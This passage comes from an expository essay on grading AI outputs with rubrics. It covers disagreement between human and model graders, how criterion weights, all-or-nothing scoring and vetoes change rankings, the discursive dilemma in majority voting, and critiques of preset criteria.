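Adding 1.6 points to all of A's marks, to correct for the apparent strictness in the bottom row, would still leave A almost 4 points below the others on the three disputed answers and put A about 1 point above them on the rest. Agreement among the examiners (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 on all 15 answers but 0.73 without the disputed three.

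Nobody regraded these answers, and all three come from the same exam question. But A marked all three in the same way, which is hard to explain as a series of slips. The written comments on one answer show that the examiners noticed the same omission and disagreed about how serious it was. Adding a sentence to the regulation could resolve the disagreement, but someone would have to decide which reading to adopt.

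Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave the same materials to 26 model judges. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the judges averaged 5 or more, close to B and C. Only one averaged below 3, and it still gave one of the answers 5.5. If a benchmark developer chooses a model judge for its agreement with the panel's average, that judge will probably follow the majority reading, and the scores will no longer reflect A's standard.

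Human essay marking can show a similar pattern. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that raters agreed fairly consistently on total scores but not on particular criteria. One rater differed from the others mainly on a single task. The paper interprets this difference as systematic, but a rater who misunderstood that task's instructions would produce the same pattern, and a second round of grading might not reveal the misunderstanding.

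### What regrading can reveal

No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas cite a pathology study to indicate how much physicians contradict themselves. In that study, 49 pathologists from eight US states interpreted 60 breast biopsy slides, then interpreted them again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement between pathologists |
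|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Atypia means that cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Pathologists agreed with one another on this diagnosis only 43% of the time, and with their own earlier diagnosis of the same case only 53% of the time. Since most of the disagreement also appears when one person repeats the diagnosis, it is weak evidence that pathologists define atypia differently.

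Different standards may explain some of the remaining gap of ten percentage points. Regrading doesn't perfectly isolate slips, because a pathologist may have changed their mind about atypia during those nine months.

Borgohain and Mariathas use the atypia result to suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual. This is only a guess. Atypia was by far the least stable diagnosis in the study, and choosing among several diagnoses from a slide differs from deciding whether a reply meets one criterion.

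Annotators can also be consistent with themselves while agreeing only modestly with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When annotators rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, their ratings were highly consistent with their earlier ones. Different standards therefore seem a much more likely explanation for their disagreement about meaning than for the pathologists' disagreement about atypia.

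The closest comparison to HealthBench is a small study of chatbot advice on nerve pain from the lower back, *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*. For five of the six chatbots, each of the two reviewers agreed more with their own earlier ratings (kappas of 0.70 to 1.00) than with the other reviewer's ratings (0.54 to 0.85). For Gemini, the reverse was true. The study used only nine clinical questions, so the standard errors are large and most of these gaps could be due to chance.

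Regrading is more informative when graders also review their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used this approach for a task in which people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They rejected some of their own labels as mistakes, but stood by enough conflicting ones to leave an average of 1.50 different labels per item.

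Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to separate four sources of disagreement: difficult items, an annotator's general tendencies, an annotator's stable reading of particular items, and passing lapses. They defined an error in two ways. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When it meant a label the annotator later rejected, ambiguous items had lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.68). Annotators thus often departed from the majority on ambiguous items but usually didn't consider this a mistake when they looked again.

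The ninefold figure is probably inflated, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotation patterns themselves. They also found that some annotators accepted particular colleagues' labels more often than general strictness would predict. However, in 4 of the 16 pairings an annotator judged their own labels, so part of the effect may come from people's tendency to approve of their own work.

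Chew and colleagues warn that a stable pattern suggests legitimate differences in interpretation but doesn't prove them. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, or because they share expertise that the others lack. Consistency is an especially weak guide with model judges. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores in five runs but matched the human experts' ratings only 71% of the time, even with the most effective prompts.

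### Predicting an expert's next score

If experts have stable standards, their past scores should help predict their future ones. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. Twenty-seven experts in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry gave 3,109 scores. The rubric covers specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need validity and market size. Each of these six dimensions has four or five levels, and each level has a written description.

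Agreement was near zero on several dimensions. Among the language technology experts, alpha ranged from −0.23 for need validity to 0.48 for market size. Among the materials chemists, it ranged from −0.28 for technical validity to 0.46 for innovativeness. A negative alpha means more disagreement than chance would produce. Agreement may have been low partly because experts didn't score the later dimensions for ideas that were too vague or, in some cases, technically unsuitable. The remaining ideas were more alike, which lowers alpha for the same reason that similar exam answers lowered Lin's intraclass correlation.

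Hirota and colleagues report more agreement on which ideas were relatively strong. For each expert, they took the ideas that scored above that expert's own median. They then measured the overlap between two experts' sets using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ideas in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Using each expert's own median removes the effect of one expert marking everything a point lower.

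But the overlap can't be compared directly with alpha, because random choices score differently on the two measures. If two people each pick 10 of 20 ideas at random, they will share about 5 and pick about 15 different ideas between them, so their Jaccard similarity will be about 0.33. Random scores give an alpha of about zero. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore only slightly better than chance, even though it looks much better than an alpha of 0.05.

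The prediction test used language models as judges. One judge received only the rubric. A pooled judge also received up to nine examples scored by other experts, while a personalised judge received the same number scored by the expert whose marks it had to predict. The examples never came from the same patent as the idea being judged.

For most dimensions and model sizes, the personalised judges matched the expert's scores best. With GPT-5 mini, for example, alpha for need validity was 0.19 with pooled examples and 0.40 with personal ones. Judges given only the rubric agreed with the expert at close to chance level on many dimensions, so the written descriptions of the levels didn't convey enough about how an expert would use them.

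Correcting the judge's leniency could by itself produce much of this improvement. Suppose an expert gives four ideas 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a pooled judge gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. The judge ranks the ideas as the expert does but scores each one a point higher. From a few of the expert's low marks, it could learn to subtract a point and match every score without learning anything about what this expert values in an idea.

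Hirota and colleagues give a possible example of this. An expert and the personalised judge both scored an idea for customising medical record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the pooled judge gave it 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology, so they seem to have differed mainly in how much novelty they required for a high score. If the expert would defend the higher threshold, it is still a difference in standards, but raising or lowering every mark could correct for it.

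Comparing ideas within each expert's own ranking removes most of the effect of leniency. The next table gives the Jaccard similarity between the set of ideas the judge scored above its median and the set the expert scored above theirs. It also gives the share of the expert's top half that is also in the judge's top half, which would be about 0.5 by chance.

| Dimension | Jaccard, pooled | Jaccard, personalised | Top half, pooled | Top half, personalised |
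|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Technical validity | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Innovativeness | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Need validity | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Market size | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The personalised judges did better than the pooled judges on five of the six dimensions by the first measure and on four by the second. Their advantage was largest for technical validity and market size, where the pooled judges identified the expert's top half of ideas no better than chance. On these dimensions, experts seem to differ in which ideas they prefer as well as in how generously they mark, and their preferences carry over to new ideas.

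The other dimensions don't all fit this account. Experts disagreed just as much about competitive advantage, but using each expert's own past scores made predictions hardly any more accurate. Their disagreement there may be mostly noise, or nine examples may be too few for a model to learn each expert's standard. On innovativeness, where experts agreed relatively well, the pooled judges did better. If experts share a standard, examples from several people may convey it better than examples from one.

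These comparisons don't remove leniency completely. With only four or five possible scores, many ideas tie at the median, so an expert's strictness affects how many ideas fall above it. A personalised judge can copy that pattern and gain some overlap with the expert. Hirota and colleagues also give no uncertainty intervals for these figures, so differences of one or two hundredths shouldn't count for much.

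Further evidence offered for stable standards is that when two experts' scores agreed more, their personalised judges also wrote more similar explanations (a correlation of 0.31). But the judges were given only the experts' scores, not their reasons. Two models given similar scores may well produce similar explanations, whatever the experts were thinking.

A stronger test would match the experts for leniency. One judge would be given examples from the target expert, and another would be given examples from a different expert with the same average and spread of scores on that dimension. If the first judge predicted the target expert's scores better, leniency couldn't be the reason. Having the experts score some ideas twice would also show how accurate any prediction could be, since no judge can reliably predict a score that the expert wouldn't repeat.

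## How weights and scoring rules decide what matters most

When two graders have both written down their verdicts and weights, arithmetic can show how much of the gap between their marks comes from each. If a mark S is the sum of weight times verdict, Σ w·v, then the gap between graders A and B is

S(A) − S(B) = Σ mean(w) × (vA − vB) + Σ mean(v) × (wA − wB)

where mean(w) and mean(v) are the averages of the two graders' weights and verdicts on a criterion. The sum containing vA − vB comes from different verdicts, and the sum containing wA − wB comes from different weights. For the two physicians who gave the chest pain reply 0.8 and 0.5, the result is:

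| Criterion | Gap from verdicts | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 0.3 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0 |
| Uses plain words | 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Differences in verdicts account for 0.2 of the gap, and differences in weights account for 0.1. The duration question contributes nothing, even though B gave it twice the weight that A did. Because the weights add up to 1, B's extra 0.2 for duration had to come from the plain-words question, and the formula counts the effect of that shift under plain words.

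Using the midpoint between the two graders is a convention. If A adopted B's verdict on plain words, A's mark would fall to 0.5, the same as B's, and verdicts would seem to explain the whole gap. If B adopted A's verdict instead, B's mark would rise only to 0.6, so verdicts would explain 0.1 and weights 0.2. The formula averages these two results.

Keeping the figures for each criterion is useful because differences between graders can cancel out in the totals. Physicians A and C both gave the reply 0.8, and the differences in their verdicts and in their weights each have a net effect of zero. But C's mark is 0.30 higher than A's on duration and 0.30 lower on plain words.

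The formula also works for graders with different lists, because an omitted criterion has a weight of zero. Physicians D and E agreed about every requirement but scored a reply at 0.75 and 0.25, so the whole gap of 0.5 comes from weights. Calculating this requires D's verdicts on the criteria that only E listed, and E's verdicts on those that only D listed. The BusinessCaseBench experiment with three annotators didn't collect such verdicts.

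### Weights that nobody chose

Suppose a physician writes four criteria, one about safety and three about communication, and gives each of them five points. No criterion looks more important than another, but communication carries 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the score. In a tree like PaperBench's, with equal weights for a safety branch and a communication branch, communication carries 50%. The difference can change which of two replies wins:

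| Reply | Safety criteria met | Communication criteria met | Flat list | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly but unsafe | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Safe but blunt | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Whoever builds a tree still has to choose its branches. If the physician had made "wording" and "tone" separate branches next to safety, with equal weights, communication would account for two-thirds of the score.

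*Not All Criteria Matter* illustrates the same problem with a question about the capital of France. A reply with the wrong city outscores one that says Paris because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, three overlapping criteria give a reply credit three times for the same recommendation.

Averaging can also produce weights that nobody intended. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on financial questions that require calling data tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. A model judge rates six of them, which together carry 67% of the weight, and the other three are computed by formula. Only two of the nine metrics concern the final answer, so it carries 22% of the weight.

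Even these percentages overstate the influence of some metrics. Cao and colleagues divide the judge's 1-to-5 ratings by five, so the worst rating still earns 0.2. The judge's metrics therefore account for about 62% of the score's possible range. The metric for avoiding duplicate tool calls has the same nominal weight as the one for choosing the right tools, but it does much less to separate the models. All 13 models scored at least 0.90 on duplicates, while their scores for choosing tools ran from 0.11 to 0.90.

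Rubric authors can correct for uneven detail by giving each communication criterion fewer points, but people tend to correct too little. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of a decision with three objectives, divided into three to six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was split into more attributes. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from overall judgments. They suggest that spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to call to mind.

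*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they are shown, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Suppose a physician thinks safety deserves 70% of the score and always adjusts halfway. If there are two branches, safety and communication, safety starts at 50% and ends at 60%. If there are four separate criteria, one of them safety, it starts at 25% and ends at 47.5%. The weight changes even though the physician's opinion of safety is the same. These studies weren't about rubrics, but distributing points among criteria is a very similar task.

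A weight also depends on how bad a failure the author has in mind. In decision theory, an attribute needs more weight when its outcomes cover a wider range. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. When weighting "uses plain words", physician A might imagine a reply that no patient could follow, while physician B imagines a reply with one unexplained term. A could then assign a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.1 even though they share the same values, because they disagree about what the criterion means.

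### When a change of weights can change a ranking

If a grader scores outputs P and Q with the same weights, the difference between them is

S(P) − S(Q) = Σ w × (vP − vQ)

Criteria that both outputs meet, or both fail, don't affect which one scores higher. If output P meets every criterion that output Q meets and at least one more, no set of non-negative weights can put Q ahead. Weights can reverse a ranking only when each output meets a criterion the other fails, as with the friendly reply and the blunt one.

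*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how this was useful in a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, while opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those dimensions. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The resulting choice had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people, so it beat the standard bullet under any weights.

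Weights still mattered for choosing among the best candidates. Dawes notes that for eight of the bullets, any alternative that was better on stopping power or harm was worse on the other. Any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Equal weights weren't neutral either. They in effect gave harm two-thirds of the weight, because two of the three dimensions, serious injury and harm to bystanders, were almost perfectly correlated.

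In *FinTrace*'s results, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest overall score and equals or beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no set of non-negative weights can put Sonnet ahead. Only four of the 13 models could come first under any such weights. One of them is Qwen-3.5-9B, which came last overall but has perfect scores on both efficiency metrics because it makes so few tool calls.

GPT-5.4 came third overall but scored highest on factual correctness. If the other eight metrics share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.4 passes Sonnet once correctness counts for about 25% of the score, and passes Opus at about 48%. Someone who cares mainly about correct answers could reasonably choose weights like these.

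Cao and colleagues report that their ranking is stable under other ways of combining the metrics. They dropped each metric in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the average with the median. Kendall's tau with the original ranking never fell below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. The top three stayed the same. But none of their weighted averages gave correctness more than 17% of the score, so these tests show stability only under modest changes. Changing the model judge had slightly more effect, reversing two pairs, including the pair of Sonnet and GPT-5.4.

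### Whether better weights make better scores

The classic argument that weights hardly matter comes from research on predicting people's performance. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with faculty members' later ratings of graduate students. The correlation was only 0.38 when the weights were fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest. Random weights, with only their signs fixed in advance, averaged 0.39. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

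Equal weights do well because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to be similar. If X and Y have the same spread and a correlation of r, then

correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

Suppose two graders score replies on the same two criteria, which vary equally, but one grader gives the first criterion double weight and the other gives the second double weight. If the criteria have a correlation of r = 0.5, the graders' total scores correlate at 0.93. That figure falls to 0.80 when r = 0, 0.50 when r = −0.5, and zero when r = −0.8. Dawes accordingly limits the claim that the choice of weights matters little to variables on a common scale that all point in the right direction and aren't negatively correlated. Rubric criteria can be negatively correlated. A reply that covers everything is rarely brief, so a grader who prizes completeness and one who prizes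 brevity could rank replies very differently.

If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80 and follow a normal distribution, they would rank about one in five randomly chosen pairs of outputs in opposite orders.

The later ratings of Oregon's students provided a test of the weights. No comparable test would show whether plain words in a chatbot's reply deserve a weight of 0.3 or 0.1 if two physicians simply value them differently.

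Two papers from October 2026 tested weights on AI outputs, using people's preferences between two replies as the standard. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, every method uses the same criteria and verdicts but different weights. The main method has GPT-4.1 compare criteria two at a time and pick the more important one. It presents each pair in both orders and treats the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 3 and safety is judged more important than two equally important criteria, the weights are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. When no set of weights matches every comparison, the method calculates a compromise (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons) and has the model reconsider badly inconsistent answers.

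The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher, with half credit for ties.

| Test set | Equal weights | Model assigns weights directly | Less weight for correlated criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
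| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 73.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% |

Pairwise comparisons gained 2.6 points on average, while asking a model for the weights directly gained almost nothing. Reducing the weight of correlated criteria, which requires no judgment of importance, was enough to get more than half of the improvement. Double counting therefore seems to be a large part of the problem with equal weights.

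The gain may be a little inflated because the researchers chose the multiple separately for each test set. However, any multiple of 2 or more beat the best rival method on average over the four sets they checked. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties. Equal weights often give two replies the same score, which earns half credit, and unequal weights produce fewer ties.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, held the criteria and verdicts fixed and found almost no benefit from changing how scores combine. They compared a flat weighted list with a tree, a correction for correlated criteria, and the two together. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the flat list matched human preferences 73.2% of the time, and the three alternatives did so 72.2% to 72.6% of the time. With Llama 3.1 405B, the rates were 73.0% for the flat list and 71.3% to 73.3% for the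 alternatives.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model had already rated the importance of each criterion in Qian and colleagues' flat list from 1 to 5, so they were comparing one reasonable set of weights with others. *Not All Criteria Matter* also finds little difference in a similar comparison on RubricBench, where importance levels assigned by a model score 78.2% and the correction for correlated criteria scores 78.0%. Together, the papers suggest that crude importance weights are somewhat better than none and that further refinement usually adds little, though pairwise comparisons may be an exception.

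Neither paper shows that weights are unimportant when graders have different standards. Two scoring methods can each be right on 73% of pairs and still pick different winners on many of them. Each pair also has only one preferred reply, so these tests can't show how the ranking would change for a person with different priorities.

Small differences may also matter more in training than in grading. *Not All Criteria Matter* used rubric scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The model's win rate on a test that corrects for reply length rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights, and to 23.5% with weights derived from pairwise comparisons.

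Weights can also reflect uncertainty rather than importance. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to criteria on which the model judge seems unsure. They put each criterion to the judge in six wordings, see how often the verdict changes, and set the weight by comparing the result with about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers are known. In their example, an anxious person asks for interview advice. The judge wrongly marks a curt reply as empathetic in tone, and this one verdict puts the curt reply ahead of a warmer one by 4/5 to 3/5.

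This method improved agreement with human preferences, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. Tone could count for little because a model finds it hard to judge, even if the rubric's author thinks it essential. The weights also differ from reply to reply. Suppose a rubric has three criteria. Reply P meets two of them with unsure verdicts (weights of 0.3 each) and clearly fails the third (0.9), so it scores 0.6/1.5, or 0.40. Reply Q clearly meets one of the criteria that P meets (0.9) and fails the other two with unsure verdicts (0.3 each), so it scores 0.9/1.5, or 0.60. Q scores higher even though P meets the same criterion and one more. That may be a sensible guess about which reply is better when verdicts are unreliable, but it doesn't reflect anyone's priorities.

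### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

The rule for combining verdicts can affect a score far more than the weights do. Patel and colleagues score each answer in BusinessCaseBench in two ways:

partial credit = criteria met / criteria in the rubric

complete answer = 1 if the answer meets every criterion, and 0 otherwise

| Model | Partial credit | Complete answers | Average partial credit on incomplete answers |
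|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For Sonnet, it is (88.4 − 49.6) / (100 − 49.6), or 77%. Fable 5 completed slightly more questions than Sonnet but did slightly worse on the rest, so Sonnet leads on partial credit. Their uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures, so neither model is clearly better. The gap between Sonnet and Gemini is much larger than chance would explain, and it grows from 6.8 points to 17.6 when only complete answers count.

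The rubrics average 13.6 criteria each. If Sonnet's misses were spread at random, it would have met every criterion on only about 19% of the questions. It did so on half, so its misses are concentrated in particular questions. The scoring rule also affects which subjects look hard. Marketing and sales has the lowest average under partial credit (80.1%), while operations and service management has the lowest share of answers that meet every criterion (25.8%).

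All-or-nothing scoring makes weights irrelevant, since an output that misses any criterion gets no credit. Graders still have to agree on whether plain words belong in the rubric, but no longer on how much they matter. Adding criteria to make a rubric clearer also makes it stricter. An output with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass a rubric of five criteria 77% of the time and a rubric of 20 criteria 36% of the time.

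Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often the more faithful measure for subjective questions, where it may be unreasonable to require every point in the instructor's solution. A user who needs a finished analysis may care more about the stricter score, 49.6%. A benchmark can publish both scores and let readers decide which matters more for their purposes.

### Penalties and vetoes

Neither of BusinessCaseBench's rules catches a false statement that the checklist doesn't cover, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An answer could meet every criterion and still contain an invented sales figure. HealthBench gives negative points for faults like this.

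A penalty for a fault isn't quite the same as credit for avoiding it. The insulin example from HealthBench has 22 positive points and 10 points of possible penalties, and a blank reply scores zero. If the rubric's author turned the penalties into credits, such as 8 points for not fabricating anything, the total would be 32 and a blank reply would score 10/32, or 0.31. Replies to this conversation would stay in the same order, but each point would be worth 1/32 of the score instead of 1/22, so differences between models' replies would have less effect on their overall averages.

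A veto is stronger than a penalty. It multiplies the weighted sum by a gate:

score = g × Σ w·v

where g is 0 if the output fails the critical criterion and 1 if it doesn't. PaperBench does this when an agent uses the original authors' code. If the aim is only to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one, a gate is unnecessary. A safety criterion with more than half of the total weight is enough, because the worst safe reply then scores above 0.5 and the best unsafe reply scores below it. The unsafe reply could still get a respectable-looking 0.45, though.

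Vetoes increase the effect of grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a safe reply on the safety criterion 5% of the time, and the reply deserves 0.9. If safety has a weight of 0.3, these errors lower the reply's score by 0.015 on average. If safety is a veto, each error reduces the score to zero, and the average loss is 0.045. With five vetoes and independent errors at the same rate, 23% of faultless replies would score zero. When two graders disagree about a veto criterion, one of them gives the reply zero, however closely they agree about everything else.

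Taking the median of a model's scores can hide complete failure on one criterion. In a robustness check, *FinTrace* notes that if Claude Opus 4.6's score for correct answers fell from 0.53 to zero, its average would drop from 0.788 to 0.729, while its median would stay at 0.828. The paper presents this as protection against extreme values, but it would be a serious flaw for anyone who considers a wrong answer disqualifying.

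### When majority verdicts contradict the majority

With several graders, someone also has to decide whether to combine their verdicts on each criterion or their overall judgments. Suppose three graders agree that an output should pass only if it is both accurate and complete:

| Grader | Accurate | Complete | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | yes | yes | yes |
| G | yes | no | no |
| H | no | yes | no |
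| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The graders voted two to one that the output meets each criterion, so a rubric filled in with the majority verdicts would pass it. But two of the three graders think it should fail. All three accept the same criteria and the same rule, and none of them has been careless or inconsistent.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the term "discursive dilemma" for cases where majority votes on separate questions contradict the majority vote on the conclusion. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts where three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Under the premise-driven approach, the judges decide the first two questions by majority and derive the verdict from those answers. Under the conclusion-driven approach, they vote directly on liability. With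 three criteria, the two approaches can give opposite results even when the vote on the conclusion is unanimous. In List and Pettit's example about a workplace safety measure, each of three conditions for a pay sacrifice has majority support, but every employee rejects the sacrifice because each thinks a different condition fails.

Other voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no method can always turn individuals' consistent judgments into consistent and complete group judgments if it must accept any combination of consistent individual judgments and treat all individuals alike and all propositions alike. A panel of graders therefore has to give up one of these requirements, for example by letting one person decide or by requiring a larger majority. With three propositions (accurate, complete, and both), more than two-thirds must agree to guarantee consistency,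 so graders F, G and H would have to be unanimous and would reach no verdict on any of the three.

When a panel fills in a rubric by majority vote, its votes on the criteria override its members' opinions of the whole output, so it doesn't treat all propositions equally. That is reasonable if the graders are better at judging criteria than at combining them. But List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which propositions should take priority. For example, a grader who is sure that the output is inadequate could take that as a reason to reconsider whether it was complete.

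List and Pettit describe a kind of disagreement that can't produce the dilemma. It requires an odd number of graders who can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. This happens if graders differ only in leniency, so that each stricter grader accepts only what the more lenient ones also accept. The majority then always matches the grader in the middle. G and H differ in more than leniency, because each accepts something that the other rejects.

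Averaging numerical marks avoids the dilemma if the graders use the same weights. With accuracy and completeness weighted at 0.5 each, F, G and H give marks of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. Averaging their verdicts on each criterion first and then applying the weights also gives 0.67, but taking the majority verdict on each criterion first gives 1.

Averaging can go wrong when graders use different weights. Physicians A and B gave the chest pain reply 0.8 and 0.5, an average of 0.65. A compromise rubric with their average weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and average verdicts (1, 0 and 0.5) gives it 0.60. The compromise score is lower because the physician who gives more weight to plain words also thinks the reply used them.

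## What rubric scores miss in an expert's overall judgment

Suppose physician A goes back to the chest pain reply, which scored 0.8 under A's own rubric. A stands by all three verdicts and their weights, but still thinks the reply deserves no more than 0.4. The verdicts and weights fully determine the score, so something else must explain the gap.

The rubric may leave out something that matters to A, or score two qualities separately when A judges them together. Its yes-or-no verdicts may also be too coarse, since a reply that urges emergency care in its last line gets the same score of 1 as a reply that opens with that advice. But A's overall impression could also be wrong, for example if clumsy prose made sound advice seem worse than it was. In that case, changing the rubric to fit A's impression would make the rubric worse.

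### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that gaps between rubric scores and overall judgment are unavoidable when markers grade complex work criterion by criterion and combine the results with a formula. The argument covers work with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. In conversations with Sadler, university teachers recognised cases of brilliant work that didn't excel on every criterion, and of work that did well on every criterion but was mediocre overall.

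Like Gerek and colleagues, Sadler treats a rubric's criteria as a sample from a larger pool. Lists for marking essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have kept going. Under Sadler's strict test, a list covers enough only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that falls short on one of its criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them but isn't good.

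Sadler also thinks some qualities may be impossible to write down. This is called tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and can't fully put into words.

Adding up the scores also causes trouble, because it lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A marker may instead think one quality so outstanding that ordinary faults hardly matter, and a weighted sum can't express either that judgment or a veto. Addition can also make graders seem to agree more than they do, because many different sets of verdicts give the same middling total. With 14 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, 3,432 combinations give exactly half marks and only one gives full marks.

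According to Sadler, when a rubric total differs from the grade teachers think the work deserves, they commonly adjust the scores on individual criteria until the two match. Some beginners choose the total first and divide it among the criteria. The criterion scores then look like reasons for the grade when they follow from it. A close match between rubric totals and overall judgments is therefore weak evidence that a rubric captures what graders value.

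Sadler doesn't report how often any of this happens, and there is no independent measure of a work's true grade to show whether the total or the overall judgment came closer. Sadler accepts that traditional overall marking also has serious faults. Markers get tired, become stricter or more lenient as they go, and judge a mediocre essay more harshly after reading several excellent ones. Sadler also exempts tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as producing a technical solution that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. This exemption nearly covers matching a paper's results in PaperBench, but not advising a frightened patient.

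### Checklists and global ratings in medical training

Medical educators have long compared the two approaches in practice. An examiner watches a trainee treat a simulated patient or carry out a procedure, then fills in a checklist of specific steps and a global rating scale, which covers broader aspects of the performance. By early 2013, 45 studies had used both with health professionals. Pooling the available figures gives these averages:

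| Reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between separate tasks in an exam | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with one another about equally well on rubric scores and global ratings. Trainees' global ratings were somewhat more consistent from one task to the next than their rubric scores, though the intervals for the two figures overlap.

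Across 16 studies, checklist and global scores had a correlation of 0.76. Disagreement between examiners limits how high this figure could go. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.78 and independent errors would correlate at only about √(0.81 × 0.78), or 0.79, even if they measured exactly the same thing. If the errors were independent, the checklists missed very little. But if the same examiner filled in both forms, a single impression could have influenced both and raised the correlation.

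The averages hide large differences between tasks. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports almost perfect agreement (an ICC of 0.99) on a 22-item checklist, which also separated novices from more experienced people. Scrubbing has a fixed procedure, whereas doctors can often handle an emergency well in more than one way. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, eight examiners reassessed 22 residents from videotape. Their checklist scores had ICCs of only 0.30 for whether actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely.

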